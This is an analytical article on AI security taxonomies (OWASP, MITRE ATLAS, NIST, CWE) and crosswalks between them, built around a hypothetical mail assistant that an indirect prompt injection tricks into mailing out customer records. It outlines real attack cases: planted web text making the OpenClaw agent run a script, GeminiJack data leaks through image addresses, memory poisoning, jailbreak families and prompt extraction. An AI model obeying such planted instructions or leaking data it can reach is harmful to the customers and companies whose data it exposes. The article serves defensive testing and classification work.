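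None of the three accounts of OWASP's method reports whether its classifiers could assign several labels to one record. If they could, the filing explanation is weaker but still possible, because a classifier cannot label an injection that the record never mentions.

Many injections may also never appear in a public vulnerability database. An advisory describes a software package that other people can install and update, but the furniture company wrote its own system prompt and chose its own permissions, so there is no package to warn about. The company might fix the assistant, inform its customers and publish nothing about how the records leaked.

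It is also possible that the voters are wrong and attackers rarely use prompt injection. Contests show that it works, but not how often criminals try it. To find out, someone would have to record how the attacker got in separately from what the attacker obtained, then count how many leaks and harmful actions began with an injection. The public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has a suitable structure, because it links incidents to both OWASP risks and adversary techniques in MITRE ATLAS. Until someone does this for OWASP's records, the filing explanation seems at least as likely as the defence effect, and the incident count is a poor reason to move prompt injection up or down.

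### Could the incidents reveal a missing category?

All ten risks from 2025 are still on the list, one under a new name. That could mean the categories are good. It could also be a result of the method, because a classifier that sorts records into existing categories can only put an unfamiliar incident into the nearest one or leave it out.

Prompt injection fell outside the top ten by incidents, so the project must have considered more than ten candidates. But a longer list has the same limit if people drew it up before sorting began.

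The project left out 1,075 records, about 14% of the total. By comparison, the ten categories would average 664 records each if every classified record had one label. The only published explanation is that the omitted records lacked detail. This is plausible, because many vulnerability reports are very short. But a record can also seem to lack detail because it doesn't contain the particular details used to assign the existing categories, and a new kind of failure would be most likely to appear in such records.

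Shifat and colleagues handled this better by labelling advisories that fitted none of the ten categories "miscellaneous", which lets someone read through them and look for a pattern. OWASP could do the same with its unclassified records, or group them by similarity before assigning categories, as the organisers of the 2026 injection contest did with their attack descriptions.

Broad definitions can also hide new risks. Help Net Security notes that several entries absorbed risks that might have become categories of their own, such as injections hidden in images. This keeps the list at ten, but a tester who tries only typed injections can still claim to cover the injection entry without testing what happens when a customer sends the furniture company a photograph with instructions in it.

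### What a ranked list is for

Talk Python, a programming podcast, calls the web version of the OWASP Top 10 an "awareness document". The list tells non-specialists which security problems deserve attention, and its ten items are few enough to remember. Andrew van der Stock of OWASP told IBM that the order of the web list "doesn't really matter" and that it is a good place to start but not the endpoint.

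The security writer Daniel Miessler has argued that OWASP's top tens are the work of a few experts with limited, biased data and a spreadsheet. He thinks the results are usually good and mainly wants OWASP to be honest about how it gets them. The 2026 edition is an improvement by his standard because its leaders state how much weight they gave to judgement and where it departs from the data.

A tester needs a different order, because the importance of a risk depends on the application. If the furniture company's assistant has no document store, most of the ninth entry does not apply. The tenth may be urgent, because the assistant drafts mail that customers will open. A tester who worked down the list and ran out of time after five entries would not reach the tenth.

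The entries also need different kinds of tests. A tester can check for prompt injection by planting a message. To find out whether the company downloaded a compromised model, the tester would do better to check where the model and its software came from than to send messages to the assistant. Testing for Misinformation requires someone who knows the right answers, and testing for Unbounded Consumption requires a record of what each request costs.

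Because the entries overlap, counting how many were covered can exaggerate how much testing was done. The message used to rob the furniture company falls under three entries, so a report could truthfully claim to cover three of the ten after that one test. Ten weak tests, one for each entry, would count as covering all ten. The company couldn't learn from either figure how the assistant would respond to a different message.

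The LLM list covers the model as one component of an application, and OWASP has a separate list for agents. The mail assistant falls under both lists if it sends replies on its own.

The project leaders' main advice is to build the surrounding system so that a manipulated model cannot do serious harm. This suggests a test that needs no attack prompt. The furniture company's tester can assume that the injection has succeeded, send the assistant's tools the request that a manipulated assistant would send, and see whether they return several hundred records. The result depends on permissions, which stay the same between attempts, so the tester avoids relying on prompts that work only some of the time. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth makes a similar point in ReversingLabs, that a model's permissions can be fixed even though its behaviour is probabilistic.

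Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, worries that companies will respond to this advice by adding one approval step after another. He prefers systems that quickly detect and repair their own failures, and he argues that an AI needs more agency to do that. His approach may suit reversible faults, such as a wrong entry in a customer's file. It is much less suitable for data theft, because the records have already left the company by the time the system detects the theft.

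## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of what adversaries do

MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) catalogues the steps attackers take, which OWASP entries do not record. MITRE developed it with Microsoft and other partners. It got its present name in spring 2021, when Cardiff University, Citadel AI, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and several others helped to release version 2.0.

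### What the catalogue contains

ATLAS has five main kinds of record. A tactic is the adversary's aim at one step of an attack, such as getting into a system or getting data out of it. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. A mitigation is a countermeasure, and a case study breaks a particular attack down into the techniques used.

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them, including Reconnaissance, Persistence and Exfiltration, correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access means getting some way to use or inspect the model, and AI Attack Staging means preparing the attack, for instance by training a copy of the model to practise on.

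Published totals for the other records depend on what people count. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives about 101 techniques and 57 case studies for the May 2026 release. EC-Council, a training company, gives 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations without naming a release. EC-Council's technique total probably includes about 69 sub-techniques. MITRE added at least one more on 31 July.

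### The entry for prompt injection

LLM Prompt Injection has the identifier AML.T0051. MITRE created the entry in October 2023 and last changed it in May 2026. A platform field lists the systems a technique applies to, in this case generative and agentic AI. Many entries, such as Phishing, also link to an equivalent ATT&CK technique, but prompt injection does not.

PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, places the entry under the Execution tactic, which covers running malicious code. The placement is reasonable because a model may carry out a sentence in an email as an instruction, even though the sentence isn't code in the usual sense.

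The entry has three sub-techniques: direct, indirect and triggered injection. A triggered injection takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's environment. MITRE added this sub-technique in November 2025 and applies it only to agents.

These forms overlap because "direct" and "indirect" describe the route a prompt takes, while "triggered" describes what activates it. The message used to rob the furniture company was indirect because the assistant encountered it while reading mail. If the message's arrival started the assistant, it was also triggered, since MITRE lists incoming emails among the events that can activate an agent. So two careful testers could file the same test under different identifiers.

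PromptRiskDB links two mitigations to the direct form and two to the indirect form. AI Telemetry Logging, which appears under both, means recording the model's inputs and outputs so that someone can spot unsafe prompts. Logging would help the furniture company find out how its records got out, but it wouldn't stop the theft unless someone or something acted on the log in time. MITRE also has a catalogue of defences called D3FEND, which infers suitable defences from the files, messages and other objects that an attack touches. D3FEND lists AML.T0051 but has no such objects for it yet.

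### What the maturity labels mean

Each technique has a maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" requires a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system. "Realized" requires a real adversary to have used it in an incident.

The label does not measure how common or damaging an attack is, and one incident can be enough for "Realized". Each label applies only to its own entry. Prompt injection as a whole and its direct form are Realized, but the indirect and triggered forms are only Demonstrated. A vendor who tests indirect injection but advertises the parent technique's label overstates the evidence.

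Some labels seem to be out of date. Deepfake-assisted phishing is labelled only Feasible in the July file, but MITRE's own description of it cites real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Planting instructions in an assistant's memory is labelled only Demonstrated, but the security company Intrinsec's review of attacks on businesses, *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, cites a February 2026 Microsoft report of 31 companies trying to do this. They had put prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember the companies as trusted sources.

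MITRE may not count pushy marketing as an attack, or may not have updated the label. Either way, it is safer to treat a label as the minimum that someone has demonstrated. The furniture company should not delay testing for indirect injection just because MITRE labels it one level below direct injection.

### Attacks as sequences

The ATLAS case study *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, from February 2026, concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer. According to the summary on PromptRiskDB, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that instructions planted in a web page could make OpenClaw silently run a malicious script.

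The steps in this summary match several entries in the July file. Fetching a hostile page on a user's behalf, as the agent does, falls under Drive-by Compromise. Getting the model to obey the planted text is an indirect prompt injection. Running the script fits Command and Scripting Interpreter, a technique ATLAS shares with ATT&CK. The attack then reaches the Command and Control tactic, in which an adversary communicates with a compromised system to direct it.

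PromptRiskDB marks this case as an exercise because it was a demonstration by researchers. EC-Council and CyberDefenders both call the 57 case studies "real", which could suggest that criminals carried out all 57 attacks.

In OWASP's list, the OpenClaw attack could go under Prompt Injection or Excessive Agency, but neither label shows that a web page led to a script, which led to remote control. The table also presents the theft from the furniture company as a sequence, adding a first step that the thief might well have taken.

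| What happens | Adversary's aim (tactic) | ATLAS technique | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief writes to the service desk and judges from the reply whether an AI handles the mail | Reconnaissance | Active Scanning | Realized |
| The thief hides instructions in a message so that the clerk will not notice them | Defense Evasion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Demonstrated |
| The assistant reads the message and follows the instructions | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated |
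| The assistant looks up several hundred customers | Collection | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Demonstrated |
| The assistant mails the records to an outside address | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized |

The tester can check each row separately. If the assistant can look up only the customer who wrote the message, the theft fails at the fourth row even though the injection succeeded. A test that reported only "no records leaked" would not show whether the model had resisted the instructions or the permissions had blocked the theft. The sequence can also reveal warning signs, such as a short message asking about opening hours, which looks harmless unless someone knows that thieves use such messages to find out whether a machine is answering.

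The 57 case studies record both how the attacker got in and what resulted, so they show that a prompt injection can lead to a leak. They cannot show how often this happens, or whether OWASP's incident count understates prompt injection, because they are too few and are not a random sample.

### How agents came into ATLAS

Since 2023, ATLAS has had an entry about models that use tools, but the first group of techniques written specifically for agents arrived at the end of September 2025. Zenity, which sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on these 14 techniques and sub-techniques, basing them on its own research and other published work. They include tampering with an agent's memory, stealing passwords from its configuration files and using its tools to send data out.

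In the July 2026 file, 13 of the 14 are still Demonstrated. The exception, sending data out through a tool, is Realized, and MITRE cites a real case in which attackers used a poisoned tool server to steal private user data. So much of the early evidence on agents came from people whose job is to show that agents can be attacked, some of whom sell defenses against such attacks. Their demonstrations may be sound, but they are weak evidence of what criminals prefer to do.

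MITRE added more agent entries in 2026. They cover poisoned tools that a victim's agent may call (January), attacks that trap an agent in expensive loops (March) and the collection of agents' configuration files (April). Cunningham (2026) credits a project called Secure AI with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense ran the project with companies that included Sopra Steria, Standard Chartered and Verizon Business. During the project, MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases and produced its first rapid response report. The web overview *MITRE Corporation* attributes seven new techniques to a single investigation of OpenClaw in February.

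The table's counts for 2021 and September 2025 come from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) and its 2025 release notes. Later figures come from CyberDefenders and two security vendors, Vectra AI (*MITRE ATLAS explained*) and ThreatConnect. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 30 | 17 | – | 15 |
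| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 (5.5.0) | 97 | 58 | – | – |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | about 101 | – | – | 57 |

Because ATLAS grows this fast, a coverage figure means little without the release it refers to. A test suite that tested the same 40 techniques throughout covered 48% of ATLAS techniques in November 2025 and 40% the following May.

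### ATT&CK for the conventional steps

Many attacks on AI systems begin with an ordinary break-in. Intrinsec notes that much of the harm observed in businesses comes from phishing or stolen accounts, combined with AI features that have too much access. ATT&CK describes such break-ins in far more detail than ATLAS. The part of ATT&CK that covers business networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October.

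Intrinsec uses ATLAS for the steps specific to AI and ATT&CK for the rest of the intrusion. One of its examples is GeminiJack, a flaw Noma Security found in Google's Gemini Enterprise. An attacker planted instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, even without opening the document, Gemini retrieved the planted text, searched for confidential company data and leaked it through the address of an image in its answer.

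Intrinsec assigns the planted instructions and the image to ATLAS techniques, and uses ATT&CK for the search through company files and the transfer of data over the web. This is practical because security teams often already have monitoring rules organised by ATT&CK technique and can reuse them for the search and the transfer. Direct prompt injection is harder to place in ATT&CK because, according to Intrinsec, it often shows up as a model breaking its rules, with no distinct intrusion step to record.

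ATLAS and ATT&CK overlap, because ATLAS contains its own versions of many ATT&CK techniques. For example, both catalogues list logging in with a stolen password as Valid Accounts, but under different identifiers. Intrinsec includes both identifiers in its row on assistants with too many permissions, so anyone who adds up the identifiers in that row will count the same technique twice. The overlap is growing, as the October 2026 release of ATT&CK also added techniques aimed at AI.

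ATLAS and ATT&CK can also become inconsistent as they are updated. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS's July file still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, linked to the ATT&CK identifier TA0005. According to the security company SCYTHE, that identifier now belongs to Stealth. A reader who follows the link to learn how attackers disable an agent's safeguards will instead find a page about how they hide.

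### One identifier, many prompts

Nearly all of the roughly 600,000 HackAPrompt entries would fall under one identifier, AML.T0051.000, which covers direct prompt injection. The 27 strategies in the 2026 agent contest were all ways to carry out indirect injection, AML.T0051.001, although ATLAS has separate entries for a few refinements such as obfuscation. If a report marks either identifier as "tested", the test could have used one weak prompt or thousands of good ones.

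Entries also vary greatly in breadth. LLM Jailbreak covers nine common ways of wording a prompt, automated searches for prompts that work, and changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). One sub-technique covers only manipulating citations in an AI system's answers. Each counts as one entry, so testing citation manipulation raises the percentage of entries tested as much as testing everything under LLM Jailbreak.

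Near-duplicate entries also distort the percentage. Extract LLM System Prompt covers stealing the developer's instructions as valuable property, while a sub-technique called System Prompt covers discovering the same text to help plan further attacks. One test could cover both, but MITRE gives the theft a maturity label of Feasible and the discovery a label of Demonstrated.

Other entries can't be tested on an application at all. Consumer Hardware, for example, is about adversaries buying their own computers. The furniture company therefore has no reason to aim for 100% coverage of ATLAS. It would do better to choose the techniques that someone could use against its mail assistant, state how many there are, and report coverage of those. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the software consultancy Thoughtworks recommends that teams assess ATLAS, because without a shared vocabulary they often overlook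 security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Working through a list of 101 techniques can easily become a checkbox exercise too.

ATLAS also depends on somebody showing that an attack works. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection early in 2023, but ATLAS had no entry for it until October. Monthly releases should shorten such delays, but they can't help with attacks that nobody reports. If the furniture company keeps the theft secret, ATLAS will gain no case study from it, and if the thief used a new method, the next company's tester won't find that method in the catalogue.

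## NIST's taxonomy of attacks and the CWE list of software weaknesses

An ATLAS entry describes one step of an attack. NIST's taxonomy groups attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker must control to get it. CWE entries describe mistakes in a product's design, code or configuration, rather than attackers. The furniture company could use the NIST taxonomy to work out who can attack its mail assistant, and CWE to work out what to repair.

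### How NIST sorts attacks on generative AI

In the latest edition of the taxonomy, published in March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive AI, such as a program that recognises road signs, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They sort attacks on generative AI by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge.

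The stages divide mainly into training and deployment. Attacks during training corrupt the model before anyone uses it, and attacks during deployment usually work through the finished model's input.

NIST's taxonomy lists four attacker objectives. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system properly. An integrity violation makes the system serve the attacker's purpose instead of its intended one. A privacy compromise gives the attacker restricted information, such as training data, details of the model or documents the model can read. Misuse enablement gets around the owner's restrictions on output, such as a rule against harmful advice. Vassilev and colleagues don't divide misuse by type of harm, because attackers often use the same methods whatever they plan to do with the output.

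NIST's taxonomy also defines four attacker capabilities. An attacker with training data control can insert or change training examples, and one with model control can change the model's parameters. An attacker with query access can send the model input, and one with resource control can change something the model will read while it is running, such as a web page.

At the furniture company, the clerk has query access. Anyone who knows the service desk's address has resource control, because the assistant reads whatever arrives there. The model's supplier has model control. Someone with no connection to either company may have some training data control, because developers collect training text from the public web, and an attacker may be able to buy a web domain on a published list of training sources and replace its content. The tester can list these possible attackers without any attack prompts,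 whereas a collection of typed jailbreaks would represent only the clerk.

Attackers' knowledge of a model ranges from white-box, which includes the model's weights, to black-box, which means almost no knowledge. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection, because some attacks developed on models with public weights also work on closed ones.

### What the identifiers stand for

The 2025 edition added an index that gives each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.015. The first two digits give its heading: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for supply chain. The first four headings are objectives, but the supply chain is a route into the system. The table lists the classes in the generative AI half of the index.

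| Identifier | Class | What it means | Headings in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| .013 | Data Poisoning | The attacker controls part of the training data | Availability, integrity |
| .015 | Indirect Prompt Injection | The attacker plants instructions in something the model will read | Availability, integrity, privacy |
| .018 | Prompt Injection | The system's main user attacks it through the input | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
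| .023 | Backdoor Poisoning | Poisoning makes the model do what the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern appears in the input | Integrity, privacy |
| .024 | Targeted Poisoning | Poisoning changes the model's response to a few chosen inputs | Integrity |
| .027 | Misaligned Outputs | The output serves the attacker, as when a summary is deliberately wrong | Integrity |
| .033 | Membership Inference | The attacker finds out whether a record was in the training data | Privacy |
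| .035 | Prompt Extraction | The attacker obtains the system prompt or other hidden text | Privacy |
| .036 | Leaking information from user interactions | Planted instructions make the model coax information out of the user and pass it on | Privacy |
| .037 | Training Data Attacks | The attack takes place during training | Privacy |
| .038 | Data Extraction | The attacker obtains sensitive training data, text given to the model or details of the model | Privacy |
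| .039 | Compromising connected resources | The system leaks private information from resources it can access | Privacy |
| .051 | Model Poisoning | The attacker tampers with a model or offers a malicious one | Supply chain |

The theft of the customer records is an indirect prompt injection (.015) that compromises connected resources (.039). NIST's examples under .039 include a mail client that forwards messages to an attacker. If the planted text had instead made the assistant send copies of the text to every customer, the injection would still have been .015, but the objective would have been an integrity violation.

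Readers therefore can't tell the attacker's objective from an identifier alone. The identifier for prompt injection, .018, begins with 01, the code for availability, but the class also appears under three other headings. The generative half of the index has 20 lines but only 13 distinct identifiers, so a vendor who tests only .018 could claim to cover four of the 20 lines or one of the 13 identifiers.

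Model poisoning, by contrast, has three identifiers in the full index: .011 for attacks on the availability of predictive AI, .026 for attacks on its integrity, and .051 for the supply chain.

Some index entries also differ from the text they refer to. The index calls .018 "Prompt Injection", but the text uses it for every direct prompting attack, including the jailbreak of a bare model. The index puts .037 under privacy, although the passage with that number is about poisoned data and models. The index omits two numbers that appear in the text: .016, for indirect injections that disrupt a service, and .017, for those that do so with a time-consuming task. It also omits fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals.

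In June 2025, NIST announced on its web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues that the page where the index begins contains an error, which a future version would correct. A human reader can work around such problems, but a program that relies on the index will not find .016. The problems are therefore more serious for the uses Vassilev has in mind, which include precise references to attacks and an interface through which other software could look up the taxonomy.

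The identifiers are also coarse. A single one, .018, covers several families of jailbreak that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Some use automated search to find text that makes the model comply. Others exploit conflicts between the model's training to follow instructions and its safety training, or put a request into a form that safety training did not include, such as a less common language. In a further family, one model writes attacks on another, and a third judges the results. A tester who wants to try each family has to take the list from the taxonomy's text, and a test report that gives only the identifier won't show which families the tester tried.

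For some classes of attack, a short list of prompts may be enough to reveal a problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The furniture company's tester could start with such a set for .035 and write new attacks only if those queries fail.

### CWE and its entries on AI

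CWE grew out of work on flaws in ordinary software. A record in a companion list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), describes a flaw in a particular product. A CWE entry describes the kind of mistake that causes such flaws, so thousands of CVE records can refer to the same CWE entry.

MITRE arranges weaknesses by how abstract they are. Pillars are the most general, followed by classes, bases and variants. A base is specific enough to come with methods of detection and prevention, and a variant usually concerns one language or technology.

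MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published in April 2026, brings together 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list. Four of them are specific to AI:

| Entry | Level | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | Class | A system that recognises images, sounds or other complex data does not properly detect or handle inputs altered to fool it |
| CWE-1426 | Base | A product does not sufficiently check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy |
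| CWE-1427 | Base | A product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the user's input from the developer's directives |
| CWE-1434 | Base | A generative model's settings produce an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected output |

The last three concern generative AI. MITRE added CWE-1426 in version 4.15 of the list, and it announced CWE-1434 in September 2025 (MITRE, 2025). CWE-1039 is older, but MITRE made major updates to it in April 2025, according to *CWE Version 4.17 Now Available* (MITRE, 2025).

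CWE-1434 shows how much the weaknesses in CWE differ from the attacks in NIST's taxonomy. It covers developer mistakes such as setting a model's output to be too random. Such a mistake can do harm without an attacker, so NIST's taxonomy has no category for it.

The other 13 weaknesses also occur in software without AI. They include command injection, missing authorization and running with unnecessary privileges. MITRE gives "Excessive Agency", the name of an OWASP risk, as another term for unnecessary privileges. MITRE also observes that many reported AI vulnerabilities are ordinary weaknesses, because AI products contain so much ordinary software.

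### A close look at CWE-1427

CWE-1427's full name is Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting. Its parent is CWE-77, the class for command injection, in which a product builds a command from outside input without neutralising special elements that could change the command's meaning. In many command languages, a semicolon can end one command and start another. The developer can prevent this by marking the semicolon as ordinary text.

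Prompt injection has the same structure, but the injected text may contain no special characters such as semicolons. MITRE notes that an attacker can use plain human language, and leaves "special elements" out of the name of CWE-1427. Looking for special characters, the most useful remedy for the parent weakness, therefore can't be relied on to catch prompt injection.

MITRE allows analysts to assign CWE-1427 to real vulnerabilities if the root cause is poor neutralisation while the prompt is being built. It says another weakness may fit better when the prompt comes from an untrustworthy third party, as in an indirect injection, but doesn't name that weakness. Yet its longer description of CWE-1427 warns about text from outside sources such as Wikipedia, which is how many indirect injections arrive. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree about the furniture company. One might choose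 CWE-1427 because outside text entered the prompt, while the other might reject it because that text came from a third party.

The second of MITRE's two invented examples is a joke-telling agent that has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it to a user who asks about it. MITRE's corrected version adds instructions telling the model to refuse such requests, and MITRE considers the risk "significantly mitigated". MITRE then suggests a redesign that keeps the secret out of the prompt. The model could misinterpret the added instructions, but it cannot reveal a token it never received, so only the redesign is a repair in the usual sense.

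Elsewhere in the entry, MITRE is more cautious, rating prompts that separate the user's input from the developer's instructions as only moderately effective. It also recommends running each test several times and testing again whenever the model or its weights change.

The entry lists four real vulnerabilities. In one, an injection made a service fetch data from any address the attacker chose. In another, an email-analysis product could leak its system prompts and sensitive data. The other two, in a library that writes database queries and in a business dashboard, let an attacker run code. A developer could limit much of this damage without making the model harder to fool, for example by restricting which addresses the service may contact.

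### Is prompt injection a weakness of the application?

Prompt injection may not belong on the CWE list. Developers normally expect to be able to fix a weakness on the list, but no known filter fully separates instructions from data in a prompt.

MITRE's approach to weaknesses supports including it. MITRE describes most weaknesses by a product's insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. MITRE also suggests that the distinction between control and data may matter less than many AI researchers believe. On this view, a weakness can be real even if its remedy lies outside the code. The furniture company chose to put strangers' mail into the same prompt as its own instructions and to let the result trigger lookups, so it shares responsibility for the theft even though another company built the model.

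MITRE's listing of CWE-1039 is a precedent for including a weakness that is hard to eliminate. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting inputs designed to fool a classifier is equivalent to building a classifier that such inputs cannot fool, which is inherently difficult.

When incident records describe only the damage, it is hard to count the leaks that began with an injection. An analyst could record that origin by adding CWE-1427.

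The argument against the label starts from its definition, which attributes the model's confusion to how the developer constructed the prompt. If David C is right, no prompt can make a model reliably distinguish instructions from data, so every application that gives a model untrusted free text would have this weakness, however careful its developer was. The label would then not help a buyer choose between two mail assistants, because it would apply to both.

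A developer can also never mark the weakness as fixed. A manager who wants to close the case may settle for a filter on incoming text, especially because MITRE rates cleaning the input as highly effective. The filter would block some attacks, but the company might then stop looking for others.

CWE-1427 can also lead developers to the wrong fix. The furniture company could rewrite its prompt many times and still lose records to a new message. Checking that the sender is entitled to the records would stop this theft, and CWE-862 (Missing Authorization) already covers the absence of such a check. CWE-441 covers confused deputies and comes close to David C's description of the problem, but MITRE did not include it among the 17 weaknesses for AI products.

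These objections are strong when CWE-1427 is the only label, but much weaker if the analyst records a chain, MITRE's term for weaknesses that an attacker exploits one after another. MITRE describes two of its four real examples this way. The analyst would label the theft as CWE-1427 followed by CWE-862. The company could then repair and test the missing authorization check, while treating the injection as a risk it can reduce but not eliminate.

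However, CWE-1039's wording, which refers to the "detection or handling" of hostile input, would suit prompt injection better than "neutralization", because a developer can handle an injection by limiting what it can do, even if nobody can neutralize it.

In April 2026 MITRE acknowledged that it was still difficult to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them, despite many discussions in its AI working group. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), CWE 5.0, released in October 2026, lets editors mark two weaknesses as overlapping, state which aspects of a weakness an entry covers, and link a countermeasure to a phase of AI development. These changes could help editors explain the boundary between CWE-1427 and a neighbouring entry.

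Version 5.0 also changed some names. In MITRE's list of changes, CWE-77 no longer has the nickname "Command Injection" after its name, and the entry for SQL injection has lost its nickname too. Both nicknames are better known as names of attacks, so removing them makes the CWE list more consistent.

### Do NIST and MITRE neglect the system around the model?

Moia and colleagues argued in September 2025 that the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS offer only limited coverage of attacks on LLM systems, which they define as the model and its interfaces, databases, processing modules and other software. Their search found 2,217 references, and their final review covered 198 on attacks and defences, so they knew the field well. But they make the criticism in a single sentence without naming a missing attack, and their table comparing 23 earlier surveys with their own includes neither NIST nor ATLAS.

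The criticism still largely applies to NIST's taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues cover some attacks on the wider system, including leaks from connected resources, but they give agent security only two paragraphs and no identifier. They identify careless handling of a model's output as a source of attacks but don't give it an identifier either. They mention outside plugins as a supply-chain risk, but their only supply-chain class is model poisoning.

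Much of this is deliberate, because Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and a malicious plugin can do harm without exploiting it. They recommend considering the full range of possible attacks, including those on software, networks and storage, which requires other lists as well.

The criticism of ATLAS is mostly out of date on agents. MITRE published its first group of agent techniques at the end of the same month and has added more since. Moia and colleagues did not include CWE in their criticism, although CWE covers many ordinary flaws in the software around a model.

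Moia and colleagues illustrate why those flaws matter with a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. Nobody had to fool the model, so none of NIST's classes for generative AI covers it. A similar fault in the furniture company's software could show one customer's records to another, even if the mail assistant resisted every injection the tester tried.

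## Crosswalks: how a category in one document is linked to another

OWASP, MITRE and NIST describe many of the same attacks in different terms, so anyone who uses more than one of their lists needs to know which entries correspond. A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one document to entries in another. The furniture company's tester could use one to find the ATLAS techniques that correspond to OWASP's Prompt Injection entry. A vendor could use the same table to claim that tests written for the OWASP list also cover ATLAS. The vendor's claim requires much stronger links than the tester's search, but many crosswalks don't state how strong their links are.

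### Five relationships between two categories

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) explains NIST's method for making such links, which is intended mainly for documents on cybersecurity and privacy. One version, based on set theory, has five possible relationships between a category A in one document and a category B in another.

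| Relationship | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A is equal to B | Both have the same content | Valid Accounts in ATLAS and Valid Accounts in ATT&CK |
| A is a subset of B | B contains everything in A and more | ATLAS's direct prompt injection and OWASP's Prompt Injection |
| A is a superset of B | A contains everything in B and more | OWASP's Data and Model Poisoning and NIST's Targeted Poisoning |
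| A intersects with B | They overlap, but each has content that the other lacks | OWASP's Sensitive Information Disclosure and ATLAS's indirect prompt injection |
| A is not related to B | They have nothing in common | ATLAS's Consumer Hardware and OWASP's Misinformation |

Whoever links two entries also gives a rationale for the link. A syntactic rationale compares the entries' wording, a semantic one compares their meaning, and a functional one compares the results of carrying them out. The choice of rationale can change the relationship assigned to the entries. Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical sentences about managing identities and credentials, from two NIST frameworks. One sentence refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both frameworks use these words for the same people.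 The examples in the table compare meanings.

NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* defines a relationship as the comparison that the developer of a mapping "asserts". "Asserts" is the right word, because a link is somebody's judgement and can be wrong.

The type of link determines what a vendor can claim. Direct injection is a subset of OWASP's Prompt Injection, so a vendor that tests only direct injection can claim to cover only part of the OWASP entry. Converting OWASP labels to ATLAS labels is also unreliable, because a test labelled with the OWASP entry might use a typed message, an attachment or a photograph, and the ATLAS sub-technique can't be identified from the label. Labels from two documents are interchangeable only if the entries they refer to are equal.

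### Links without a type

According to Scarfone and colleagues, many existing mappings don't include how two entries are related. NIST accepts such mappings and calls them concept crosswalks. They are quick to make and useful for pointing readers to more information, but readers still have to study both documents to find out what each link means.

Scarfone and colleagues therefore ask mappers to write down their assumptions before they begin: who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of entries it links, in which direction the links run, and how exhaustive it is. They usually recommend recording only the strongest direct links, because a mapping that included every weak one would have too many to be useful. But then a blank cell can mean either that two entries are unrelated or that the mapper thought the connection too weak to record, so it doesn't necessarily show a gap in a standard.

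Software can turn a typed mapping into an untyped one by deleting the types, but adding types to an untyped mapping requires an expert to look at each pair again. A project that starts without types to save time may therefore have to do most of the work twice.

### Threats, controls and legal duties

Links in a crosswalk can mean different things, even if a table marks them all with a tick. A link between OWASP's Prompt Injection and an ATLAS technique connects two descriptions of a threat. Many crosswalks also link threats to controls, such as the access restrictions in ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Others link threats to legal duties, such as those in the European Union's AI Act.

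The five set relationships can link one threat to another, but they don't work between a threat and a control. For example, checking whether a sender may see a customer's record is neither a subset nor a superset of prompt injection. For entries of different kinds, Scarfone and colleagues offer another style, in which one entry "supports" another if it helps achieve it. A mapper can add that the supporting entry is one possible way to achieve the other, a necessary part of it, or something that has to come first. Limiting the mail assistant to the sender's own record, for instance, is one possible way to keep other customers' records private, since the company could instead remove the lookup tool.

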